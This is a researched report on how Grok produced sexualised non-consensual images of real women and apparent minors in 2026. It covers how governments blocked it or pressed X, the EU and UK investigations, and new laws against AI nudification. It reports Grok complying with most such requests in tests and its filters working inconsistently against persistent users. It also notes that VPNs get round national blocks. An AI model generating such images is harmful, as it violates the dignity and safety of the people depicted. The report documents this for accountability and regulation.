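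The links carried no dates, so some of the material may have been older than the March subscription requirement or even the January restrictions. Grok also doesn't seem to publish by default what users make, so the collection was a small and probably unrepresentative part of the total. WIRED's findings are therefore better evidence of what xAI was hosting than of what Grok was generating. But xAI was still serving these pictures to anyone with the link five months after it had promised to deal with the problem.

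After WIRED asked about the links, the explicit pictures and videos became unavailable, and X removed posts containing them for breaking its rules. xAI could evidently take such material down quickly once alerted to it. To find it first, xAI would have had to search its own site, as a handful of journalists had done from outside.

Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit deepfakes for most of a decade, told WIRED that xAI and X may have made some changes but had still not brought Grok up to the standard of other mainstream tools. Canada's privacy commissioner also said that month that there was no evidence yet that the new restrictions worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

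### Tests and changes since July

Tests from the second half of 2026 are few and small. In NPR's July test, which Michigan Public reported, free Grok returned an error that could have come from a filter, the paywall or a technical fault. Because xAI now sells the product by subscription, a test with a free account is also weak evidence of how it works for subscribers.

The same month, Mindgard's researchers found that Grok could produce nude or violent images from requests that did not explicitly ask for them, according to Axios. xAI permits some nudity of invented adults, so not every such image would break its rules.

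Ofcom described a change to X's age checks, which The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported on 14 October as new restrictions on Grok. Ofcom had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts not verified as belonging to adults could still open pornography behind X's age gates, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said these concerns were "not directly related" to the reports about Grok that had led to its investigation. The fix may keep some children from seeing pornography on X, but it does not protect the people whose photos Grok alters.

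The company gave its fullest description of its safeguards on 23 November, the day Oregon and Virginia sued. It said it had tightened Grok Imagine's protections earlier in the year, and that classifiers now "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after". If that is accurate, xAI has added or improved the check on finished images that seemed to be missing or ineffective in January. The company also said the protections are designed to refuse "explicit" images of minors and real people. X's January promise covered revealing clothing, and a bikini picture may not count as explicit, so it is unclear whether the company still applies the broader rule.

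Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters on requests and results, and that the January measures did not fully solve the problem, as Silverman reported. Much of its evidence for the second claim comes from other people's tests and investigations. Since the reporters' second round in late January, nobody appears to have published a comparable success rate from a planned series of requests, so there is no good measure of how much Grok has improved.

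In the most recent check, Virginia's investigators tried Grok shortly before the state sued and got inconsistent results, according to Popular AI. Such partial filtering probably stops many casual users, who give up after one refusal, but is less effective against persistent ones.

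## Countries that blocked Grok or ordered X to act

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, shortly after X limited the reply account's image features to subscribers. Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three had restored access by 1 February, after X or xAI promised better safeguards. India, Japan, Brazil and Australia left Grok online and pressed X to act.

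### How a government blocks a chatbot

A government usually can't switch off a foreign website directly. Henry Aguda, the Philippine secretary for information and communications technology, said his department had no "push button" for this and that internet providers would have to do the blocking, according to GMA News' *PH to block Grok over sexualized content*. A provider can block a site by refusing to look up its address for customers or to carry traffic to that address.

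Users can get round such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country, or sometimes by changing the service that looks up web addresses. A block therefore stops casual users more effectively than determined ones. Like X's geoblocks, it also doesn't stop users abroad.

Internet providers in Malaysia blocked Grok's website and app, but a day after the order, TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) found that Grok still worked inside X. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* reported the same in the Philippines. This happened because connections to X are encrypted, so a provider can see that a customer is using X but not whether they are using Grok there. To cut off Grok's reply account, a government would have to block all of X or get X to do it. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi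 Fadzil, said the restriction applied only to Grok and not to X as a whole (Bernama, 2026).

These two blocks therefore did not affect the reply account, which had caused most of the outcry. But they covered standalone Grok, which made the most explicit pictures and had barely been restricted by xAI. They probably also disrupted the "Edit image" button on X's website, since it sent users to Grok's own site.

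| Country | Dates of the block | Main legal basis cited | What came before the lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January to 1 February | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | A written commitment from X Corp. |
| Malaysia | 11 to 23 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | X's confirmation that it had added safeguards |
| Philippines | 16 to 21 January | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 | xAI's pledges and a technical assessment by officials |

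### Indonesia

Indonesia's communication and digital ministry ordered Grok's suspension under a regulation on private online services. Article 9 requires providers to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). The word "facilitate" makes the rule relevant to Grok because it covers tools that help users make such material, as well as sites that publish it. The ministry also told X to explain the harm Grok was causing.

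The minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Fortune, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026).

The ministry routinely blocks online content. In 2025 it blocked more than 2.7 million items of what it calls negative content, about three quarters of them related to online gambling, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). On 26 January Meutya told a parliamentary committee that Grok would stay blocked while the ministry waited for "certainty of compliance".

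Less than a week later, the ministry announced that it was restoring access. X Corp. had sent Meutya a letter listing stronger technical protections, limits on access to certain features, changes to internal policies and their enforcement, and procedures for responding to incidents (RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026)). The list is too general to show what would change for Indonesian users. For example, the limits on features could have been the paywall X had introduced before the block.

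Alexander Sabar, the official who supervises online services, said the ministry would keep testing what X claimed to have done and could suspend Grok again. He called X's commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

### Malaysia

Before blocking Grok, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent the companies notices dated 3 and 8 January demanding effective technical and moderation safeguards. X Corp. replied on 7 and 9 January. The commission objected that X relied mainly on users to report images and had not addressed the risks in the tool's design, according to TechNode Global (2026).

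This objection was sound, because users can report a picture only after Grok has made and posted it, and several women had found that X left reported pictures up.

The commission cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, whose prohibitions include obscene and grossly offensive online content. It said the restriction would remain until effective safeguards were in place, particularly for women and children. On 13 January Fahmi described X's replies as inadequate and pro forma. The commission said the same day it would take legal action against X and xAI for failing to keep users safe, according to LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026). It appointed solicitors but did not specify what kind of proceedings it planned, and it doesn't appear to have announced a result.

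Ten days later the commission lifted the block. Bernama reported that X had confirmed the required security measures were in place, and that the commission accepted this "initial confirmation" subject to continued monitoring. The commission did not say what the measures were. Its statement lifting the block referred to Grok "on the X platform", although TRP had found that Grok still worked there. Either X restricted Grok after TRP's test or the commission was using the phrase loosely.

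### The Philippines

Aguda announced on 15 January that the Philippines would block Grok. The next day his department asked the telecommunications regulator to cut off Grok within 24 hours (Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026)), and the regulator ordered all internet providers to do so. Aguda argued that the government did not need X's permission because the content justified a block. He also thought it fortunate that Grok had few users in the country, so blocking it would disrupt few people.

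The legal basis was weaker than in the other two countries. The department invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act, under which people convicted of "cybersex" offences face six to twelve years in prison (GMA News). But the power to punish offenders is separate from the power to block a service, and in 2014 the Supreme Court struck down the law's "takedown clause", which would have allowed the authorities to restrict or remove suspicious websites (Global Voices, 2014).

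Aguda also cited the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 in a radio interview, according to YugaTech's *Philippines restricts Grok over child pornography concerns*. The Philippine Congress had already repealed that act and replaced it with a law on online sexual abuse and exploitation of children. The newer law may have supported a block over images of minors, but it is poorly suited to pictures of adult women. The block ended after five days, leaving little time for a court challenge.

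xAI contacted Aguda almost at once to arrange a meeting. It then promised the Philippines more than X is known to have promised Indonesia or Malaysia. It pledged to disable image manipulation features that could be used for deepfakes and to exclude pornography from the platform entirely, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). AFP described this as a plan to modify Grok for the local market. Renato Paraiso, an official at the country's cybercrime centre, said the platform would "no longer allow any content manipulation". Taken literally, that means no photo editing at all.

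### Whether officials checked the promises

Philippine officials made the clearest claim to have checked xAI's safeguards. "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," Paraiso said, as quoted in *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions* (Darang, 2026). The department said several agencies took part in a technical assessment.

There are reasons to doubt how thoroughly the Philippines resolved the matter. Three days into the block, the department already considered it resolved but gave no details of xAI's fixes, according to Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026). When the cybercrime centre announced on 21 January that it would lift the block, it still expected a formal meeting with xAI to settle the terms. The safeguards the department described were also narrower than the pledge to remove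 image manipulation altogether. They included stricter limits on requests involving real people and better enforcement of xAI's usage rules.

Malaysia accepted X's confirmation and said it would monitor the service. Indonesia planned to continually verify X's measures after restoring access. By lifting their blocks, both governments gave up their main leverage before publishing any evidence that the safeguards worked. They could block Grok again, but to justify that they would first have to find that it was still producing sexualised images, which was harder to detect because people were making many of them in private.

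Grok still complied with most requests in Reuters' second round of tests, conducted after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access. Whatever xAI had promised in Southeast Asia had therefore not fixed the chatbot everywhere. xAI may still have kept its promises in both countries, since a company can apply stricter rules to users in particular places.

### Whether the blocks changed Grok

On 14 January, X announced that it was blocking the reply account from making revealing edits worldwide, along with geoblocks. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a few days earlier, which may have influenced the decision. But X also faced a new British investigation and threats of a ban in Britain, so it is not possible to say how much the two countries' blocks contributed. The Philippine block can't have been a cause, because it started two days after the announcement.

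The case that the blocks affected standalone Grok is even weaker. If they had forced a lasting change, it should have appeared first in this version, which providers in Malaysia and the Philippines had actually blocked. But xAI kept standalone Grok's image tools free until about mid-March, well after all three countries had restored access.

The blocks did get a response from Musk's companies. They were sending journalists an automated insult at the time, but X wrote to an Indonesian minister and xAI sought a meeting with a Philippine one, evidently because they thought access to even a small market was worth some effort.

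### India's threat to X's immunity

India acted before any of the countries that blocked Grok. Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member of parliament, complained to the government about the images, and on 2 January the IT ministry sent X a formal notice. The ministry told X to remove unlawful material, review Grok's technical and governance safeguards, and report within 72 hours on what it had done. X later received an extension to 7 January.

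The ministry's threat concerned Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post if they meet certain duties of care and remove illegal material when properly notified. A platform that fails in those duties can lose this protection.

Losing this immunity could have been more serious for X than a fine, because the platform carries a vast number of posts from India. However, the ministry can't cancel the immunity by letter. A court would have to decide whether X had lost it, in a case about particular content. It is also doubtful that Section 79 covers Grok's pictures, because it protects platforms that carry other people's material, and xAI's own system made and posted these images. The companies could answer that Grok only did what users asked.

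X's first reply described its content-removal policies, but Indian officials found it short on detail about what X had done. By 11 January, officials were telling reporters that X had accepted its mistakes, blocked about 3,500 items, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised to follow Indian law. These figures are unusually specific, though they came from officials rather than X. They are far below the worldwide estimates, which run into the millions, but X may have counted only items that concerned India.

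In February India gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. The government had proposed the wider package of rules on AI-made content in October 2025, before the surge, so these changes did not originate with Grok.

### Japan's request without penalties

Japan's Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January, asked for improvements and gave them written questions. A week later the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said X had not replied.

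Onoda said Japan might issue formal guidance under its AI Promotion Act. The act relies on voluntary cooperation and has no penalties for companies that ignore such guidance, so the government's main sanction was publicity. X had announced its worldwide restrictions two days before Onoda spoke. They gave Japan part of what it wanted, but X had not visibly conceded anything to Tokyo.

### Brazil's joint demands

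In Brazil, Congress member Erika Hilton and the consumer group Idec complained to the authorities and asked them to suspend Grok. The authorities did not suspend it, but on 20 January federal prosecutors, the data protection authority and the national consumer agency jointly told X to stop Grok from making sexualised images of children, and of adults who had not consented. They also gave X 30 days to set up a way to find and remove such images already online.

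This was formally a recommendation, but prosecutors can go to court if a company ignores them, and the other two agencies can impose penalties under data protection and consumer law. Working together, the three bodies could treat the same picture as both a misuse of someone's personal data and the product of an unsafe service.

X replied that it had removed thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. On 11 February the Brazilian agencies said that X had not provided enough evidence and that their own tests showed that the problem continued. They ordered X to fix it immediately and warned of fines and legal action. The three Asian governments had largely put off testing X's claims.

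### Australia's powers over individual images

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, said in early January that it had received a small but growing number of reports about Grok. It wrote to X to ask about safeguards and began assessing the pictures in the reports.

eSafety can order a platform to remove a non-consensual intimate image, normally within 24 hours, and can seek heavy civil penalties if it refuses. This is useful to a woman who wants one particular picture taken down, since she doesn't have to persuade X's own moderators. It is a slow way to deal with a machine that posts thousands of images an hour. The legal threshold also mattered. eSafety said that the images of children it had reviewed at that stage did not meet the legal test for child sexual exploitation material, while it was still assessing the images of adults.

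### Speed, legal force and visible effect

The governments that blocked Grok acted quickly partly because they had blocked other content before. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, attributes their response to political incentives, concern for reputation and long experience of blocking pornography and gambling. The commentary rejects religious conservatism as the main explanation because other religious countries saw similar harm and did not act. Indonesia's figures for 2025 support the point about experience.

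The countries that took longer to act were generally in a stronger legal position. The Philippines blocked Grok about a day after announcing that it would, but its legal authority was the most doubtful of the three. Malaysia took eight days from its first notice, but by then it had X's written answers and could explain why they were inadequate, which would have helped it if X had sued. Brazil took longer than either, and its agencies ended up with binding orders and their own test results.

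The visible results were mostly removals. India could cite blocked posts and deleted accounts, and Brazil could cite X's claim that it had removed thousands of posts. These figures don't measure how many new images Grok was making. A block reduces use within a country while it lasts, but Trajano warns that it may also drive users to less regulated services. Trajano also warns that separate national deals could leave people unprotected where the rules are weakest, a risk that applies to xAI's plan to adapt Grok for the Philippines.

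## Platform safety law in the European Union and Britain

The European Commission and Britain's Ofcom can each fine X a share of its worldwide revenue, a much larger threat than a short block in one market. Both opened investigations into the Grok images in January 2026, but as far as is publicly known, neither had reached even a provisional finding by early December. EU and British lawmakers also added rules for the AI tools that make such images, because the older laws mainly cover the platforms that spread them.

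### How the two laws work

Under both the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and Britain's Online Safety Act, regulators judge a platform's systems and leave decisions about individual posts to the company. They check whether the platform assessed the harms its service could cause, took suitable steps against them and handled complaints properly. X can therefore break either law by skipping a risk assessment, even if no harm follows, while one illegal picture doesn't prove a breach.

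When it opened its case, Ofcom (2026) wrote that it "is not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to take down. This approach suits a mass surge of images better than Australia's orders about individual pictures do, but it is less helpful to a woman who wants one picture removed.

The two procedures follow much the same course. The European Commission described its own steps in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements.

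| Stage | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content | Assess and reduce the risk that people in Britain encounter illegal content |
| Investigation of X over Grok | Opened on 26 January 2026 | Opened on 12 January 2026 |
| Provisional finding | Preliminary findings | Provisional notice of contravention |
| Reply | X can inspect the file and answer in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators | X can respond in full |
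| Decision | A non-compliance decision, unless the Commission accepts commitments from X | A final decision, which can require specific changes |
| Maximum fine | 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The provisional finding matters most to outsiders, because until then the public can't tell whether the regulator thinks it has a case.

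### What the Digital Services Act requires of X

The strictest duties in the DSA apply to very large online platforms, which are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. X is one of them. Article 34 requires it to analyse, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design of its service and "related systems", or from how people use the service. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Article 42 covers the reports X must send to the Commission.

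Systemic risks include illegal content, but also gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis and may have been legal, but the Commission does not have to prove that each one broke a law before holding X responsible for ignoring the harm they did.

Article 34 also requires a platform to carry out an assessment before it launches anything likely to have a critical impact on its risks, because a yearly report would come too late for a feature that causes harm within days. X had several occasions for one in 2025: when the reply account began to edit photos in about April, when Grok Imagine replaced the older model in July, and when the "Edit image" button appeared in December. April looks like the clearest case, since from then on a stranger could have an altered photo published under the original. X could argue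 that the December button only exposed an existing function, but only if it had assessed that function earlier.

### The Commission's investigation

On 19 September 2025, well before the surge, the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts Grok had published that summer, according to the press release on the later investigation, which IT-Online reprinted in full.

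On 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, a period the Commission can extend. Under the order, staff may not delete test results, internal warnings or records of decisions while officials work out whether they have a case. The order is not an accusation against the company.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), they concern whether X carefully assessed and reduced the systemic risks of building Grok's functions into its platform in the EU, and whether it carried out an extra risk assessment and sent it to the Commission before launching functions with a critical impact on those risks. The Commission added that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is strong language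 for an opening notice but not a legal finding.

The same day, the Commission extended an investigation, opened in December 2023, to cover all systemic risks from the system that recommends posts to X's users. X had recently announced that it would base this system on Grok. This part of the case does not depend on Grok's altering of photos.

When the Commission opened proceedings, national regulators lost their power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, still assists the Commission because X has its EU base in Ireland. The Irish and British data protection regulators and French prosecutors could continue their own cases because they work under other laws.

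The Commission said it might impose interim measures, which are binding orders issued before a final decision, if X made no "meaningful adjustments". X had announced its worldwide block on revealing edits twelve days earlier, and the number of sexualised images had already dropped, so it was harder to argue that X had made none than it would have been at New Year. The Commission does not appear to have imposed interim measures or issued preliminary findings on Grok, and the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open in an article on 3 December.

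The Commission set no public deadline, according to CADE Project's *Commission expands DSA investigation into X to cover Grok integration*. Ten months without a finding is a long time for women whose pictures spread within hours, but it is not unusual under this law. The Commission took two years to fine X after opening its first case against the company, and more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements.

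### Whether X had to assess Grok

None of the three annual risk reports X has published under the DSA mentions Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), which summarises a forthcoming study. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. When discussing the protection of minors, X mostly wrote about age checks and children's access to the platform, neither of which addresses the harm to a child whose photo an adult has altered.

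X's obvious defence is that Grok belongs to xAI, a separate legal entity. xAI told the Canadian privacy commissioner that Grok's reply account was in many ways like any other account on X. On this view, X only hosted the pictures and would have had no more reason to write a chapter on Grok than on any other busy account.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have assessed Grok. She notes that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's own service or a related system. She wants the Commission to define "related system", because platforms can otherwise decide for themselves which products to leave out of their reports.

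She is very likely right about the reply account and the "Edit image" button. X put the button on its own pages, and the reply account operated in X's threads. Even if a court treated Grok as an outside product, Article 34 also covers risks from how people use the platform, and by January 2026 one of the most visible uses was having Grok undress strangers in images. Standalone Grok is a harder case because people can use it without opening X, and the Commission's investigation covers only Grok's deployment on the platform.

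Other recent cases suggest that the Commission treats weak risk assessments as a serious failing. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that the company had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. In preliminary findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, it described Meta's assessment as "incomplete and arbitrary". Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, concludes that risk assessments are becoming a central enforcement tool. She was writing for CCDH, which campaigns for strict enforcement and which Musk has sued, but the Temu fine is good evidence for her conclusion. X is poorly placed to defend having no risk assessment for Grok when Temu was fined for a vague one.

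CCDH estimated that users generated 23,000 sexualised images of people who looked like children, but nobody has established how many would meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle overstates this when she writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of such material. She argues that if regulators can't act where illegality is least in doubt, they will do worse on disputed subjects such as disinformation. The Commission's case is probably strongest on the missing assessment, which it can check by reading X's reports.

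### The €120 million fine and the US government

The European Commission had already fined X once, about three weeks before the surge, for breaches unrelated to the Grok images. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) imposed a €120 million fine for blue checkmarks that the Commission considered deceptive, poor transparency about advertising, and insufficient access to data for researchers.

In July 2026 the Commission approved an action plan from X, as reported in MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan almost certainly relates to the December decision, because the Commission had made no finding on Grok for X to remedy. The approval is therefore not evidence that the Commission accepted Grok's safeguards.

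X's side is challenging the fine in the EU's General Court, and part of that challenge could affect the Grok case. X.AI Holdings, the American parent of both X and Grok's developer, filed its own action on 16 February 2026. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), it argues that the Commission never designated it under the DSA and was wrong to treat it, Musk and two other X companies as a single economic entity. It also objects that the fine covers a period before the company existed.

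The court's decision matters for Grok because the maximum fine depends on the provider's turnover. If the court accepts the Commission's approach, officials could try to base the limit on the turnover of the whole group, which SpaceX has owned since February. If not, the limit might depend on X's operating company alone. The same reasoning affects the defence that Grok is another company's product. In its January press release, the Commission described Grok as a tool "developed by the provider of X", which makes sense only if X and xAI count as one provider.

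On 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge. Brett Shumate, who heads its civil division, accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That is a poor description of X, which has an Irish operating company and a very large European audience, though it may fit a holding company registered in Nevada. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, answered that the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and that the court would decide (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

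Members of Congress have also taken up the December case. The House Judiciary Committee has a copy of the decision on its website, although the Commission had marked it as sensitive and to be shared only on a need-to-know basis.

The Justice Department's public statement on its application does not cite Grok's images as a reason for supporting X, and opposing a fine over checkmarks is much easier than defending pictures of undressed children. But if X wins on who counts as the provider, the Commission's position will be weaker in both cases. Vergnolle also describes intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less. Regnier said of relations with Washington that "nothing will change because of a DSA case". Outsiders can't tell whether the pressure has slowed the Grok investigation, because the Commission's cases take years anyway.

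### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom initially moved faster than the Commission. It contacted X on 5 January 2026, demanded an explanation by 9 January and received one. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, X's Irish operating company.

Ofcom was investigating whether X had assessed the risk of people in Britain seeing illegal content, and had updated that assessment before making significant changes. It was also examining whether X took suitable steps to keep intimate images and child sexual abuse material away from British users, removed illegal content quickly and used effective age checks for pornography.

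The duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, weeks before the reply account began to edit photos, so X can't argue that it launched the function before the law applied. The duty to reassess significant changes was well established when X released the button nine months later.

British law covers what people in Britain can see, wherever the person who made the picture lives. X's geoblocks of 14 January only restricted what users in certain countries could make, so they could not satisfy the Act on their own. Ofcom also stressed that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere see. X could therefore comply by hiding an illegal picture of a woman from users in Britain, even if her friends and colleagues abroad could still see it.

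By January 2026, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms in under a year but had imposed few large fines. It had issued six fines, including one against a nudification site without proper age checks. The first to reach £1 million was against AVS Group, a pornography company much smaller than X.

### Starmer's threat and the American response

On 8 January, before Ofcom opened its investigation, Keir Starmer called the images disgraceful and said he had asked for all options to be on the table. British newspapers took this to include a ban on X. Four days later, Starmer told Labour MPs that the government would control Grok if X could not.

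Ofcom, not the prime minister, would have to ask a court to block X. The court can order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop serving it, but only in serious cases where an order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. It can make an interim order before an investigation ends, which made the threat of a block credible. But Ofcom (2026) wrote on 3 February that the law set "a high bar" for such applications and that it was unlikely to make them routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression. By then X had restricted the reply account, which further weakened the case for an urgent block.

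Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, responded to the threat of a ban by saying she would propose sanctions on Starmer and Britain if X were blocked. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, said nothing was off the table. But David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said Vice President JD Vance had agreed with him that the images were unacceptable.

None of this stopped Ofcom from opening its investigation. The more serious effect may come later, because a government that expects retaliation has a reason to prefer general AI laws to a court order against one American company. There is no direct evidence that Britain reasoned this way. On 18 February, the National Crime Agency and other British policing leaders urged Ofcom to make stronger use of its existing powers over CSAM, "as they have done recently with X", according to MLex's *UK Ofcom urged to strengthen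 enforcement of online safety regime* (2026).

### The gap for standalone Grok

Ofcom also considered investigating xAI over standalone Grok, but said on 3 February that it could not do so for illegal images. The Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines, services that publish pornography, and services on which users share material with one another. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks to one user at a time, does not search the internet and cannot produce pornography.

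Standalone Grok can produce pornography, so part of the Act may apply to it, but that part requires only age checks to keep children from viewing the material. Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok. It could therefore ask xAI about age checks, but not about Grok's use of real people's photos to make sexual images.

Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI and deciding whether to investigate its age checks, so Digital Policy Alert's summary slightly overstates the position in saying that Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom does not appear to have opened an investigation into the age checks since.

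Because of the gap, whether the Act covers a picture depends on how Grok delivers it. If the reply account posts a picture in a thread, other users can see it, and X has to deal with it under the Act. If standalone Grok makes the same picture for one user, the Act doesn't cover it until the user posts it on a regulated service. The distinction mattered more by February, because X had restricted the reply account while standalone Grok was still producing such pictures.

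In a speech on 16 February, Starmer promised to bring chatbots under the Act, saying that "no platform gets a free pass". City AM reported the speech under a headline that wrongly said he had already closed the loophole. Ofcom had pointed out two weeks earlier that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament.

### What changed in October

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints. It put aside the questions about children's access to pornography because X had fixed the faults Ofcom identified in the age checks. Ofcom made no finding on the duties it put aside and said it might return to them.

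Ofcom still has to decide whether X properly assessed the risk of intimate images and CSAM, took proportionate steps to prevent them and removed them quickly. These questions prompted the investigation. The narrower scope should help Ofcom finish sooner, but it also lets X avoid a ruling on faults that Ofcom had found, in return for correcting them.

According to its case page, Ofcom was still gathering evidence about whether it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that X had failed to meet its duties, and would issue a provisional notice only if it found such grounds. It promised another update before the end of the year. The News International went further, reporting that the case had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties.

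The October announcement also reported that X had met its targets for faster review of reports of suspected hate and terrorist content, which were part of commitments Ofcom had accepted in May. These targets do not cover Grok's images, but they show that X will agree to measurable targets with a regulator. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has announced such targets for intimate images.

### Britain's new offences

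Britain has also acted against the people who make these images. Sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, was already a crime, even if the image was made with AI. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been a crime to create such an image without consent or to request one. The offence of requesting an image fits Grok well, because the user types an instruction and a company's computer makes the image.

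The offence came too late to cover the January surge, because a new criminal law does not normally apply to earlier acts. Users who shared the pictures could still face charges under the older offence. It is less clear whether a user "shares" a picture by requesting it from a chatbot that then publishes it.

In Britain, the Sexual Offences Act's definition of an intimate image includes pictures of breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear or visible through wet or transparent clothing. Many of the pictures users requested from Grok would fit this definition, but it is less clear whether pictures of people in ordinary bikinis would. Ofcom's case is now limited to illegal content, so this doubt could affect how many of the images count against X.

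The government also planned to ban nudification tools. In January, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the ban would apply to tools designed to create intimate images without consent. By 15 October the plan had led to new criminal offences. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them. As the title indicates, these offences are aimed at people who make or supply the tools, whereas the February offence is aimed at users.

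It is uncertain whether they cover Grok. An app that only undresses people is a clear case, but xAI would argue that it designed Grok to answer questions and make all kinds of pictures, and that users misused it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, warned in January that the ban might miss general tools such as Grok. Prosecutors could point to spicy mode as evidence that xAI designed Grok for sexual content, but a setting for sexual content is different from a tool for undressing people without their consent.

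Ofcom has meanwhile been adding to platforms' duties. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November, it strengthened its rules on child abuse imagery (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). Both apply to sites and apps where such images spread, so they do more about images on X than about images that never leave standalone Grok.

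### The EU ban and whether it covers Grok

The EU added its new ban to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and directly addressed general tools. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) describes it as covering sexual and intimate content made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material.

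For adults, the law prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The consent must be for that particular use, so the broad licence in X's terms of service, which lets the company modify whatever people post, would not be enough.

A company that offers an AI system breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes a test under which a company can also break the ban with a general tool. This happens if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct reported misuse. Such safeguards could include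 safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

The ban can therefore cover Grok, including the standalone version, which the platform laws barely reach. If it had applied in January 2026, xAI would have struggled to defend itself over the photorealistic nudity that standalone Grok produced. The company had foreseen sexual deepfakes in its privacy assessment. Users needed no technical skill, and Reuters' reporters got most of their sexualised pictures just by asking.

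The position in December is harder to judge. xAI says it now checks every request and every finished image, which is the kind of safeguard the law requires. But the safeguards must also work reliably, and there has been no good public test since January. xAI's slow response to earlier reports could also count against it, because the company must correct observed or reported misuse. WIRED was still finding sexualised pictures on Grok's website in June.

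A bigger weakness of the ban is that it may not cover bikini pictures. It applies only to intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, and it expressly excludes edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts. If Grok replaces a woman's coat with an opaque bikini, the image shows much more of her body but perhaps no intimate part. The ban is much more likely to cover transparent clothing. The January surge helped bring about the ban, but on a narrow reading, the most common type of image from that surge could remain legal. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, with a consultation open until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

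The rules on children do not depend on consent and refer to the definitions in an existing EU directive on child sexual abuse. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that they also cover synthetic material not based on a photo of a real child.

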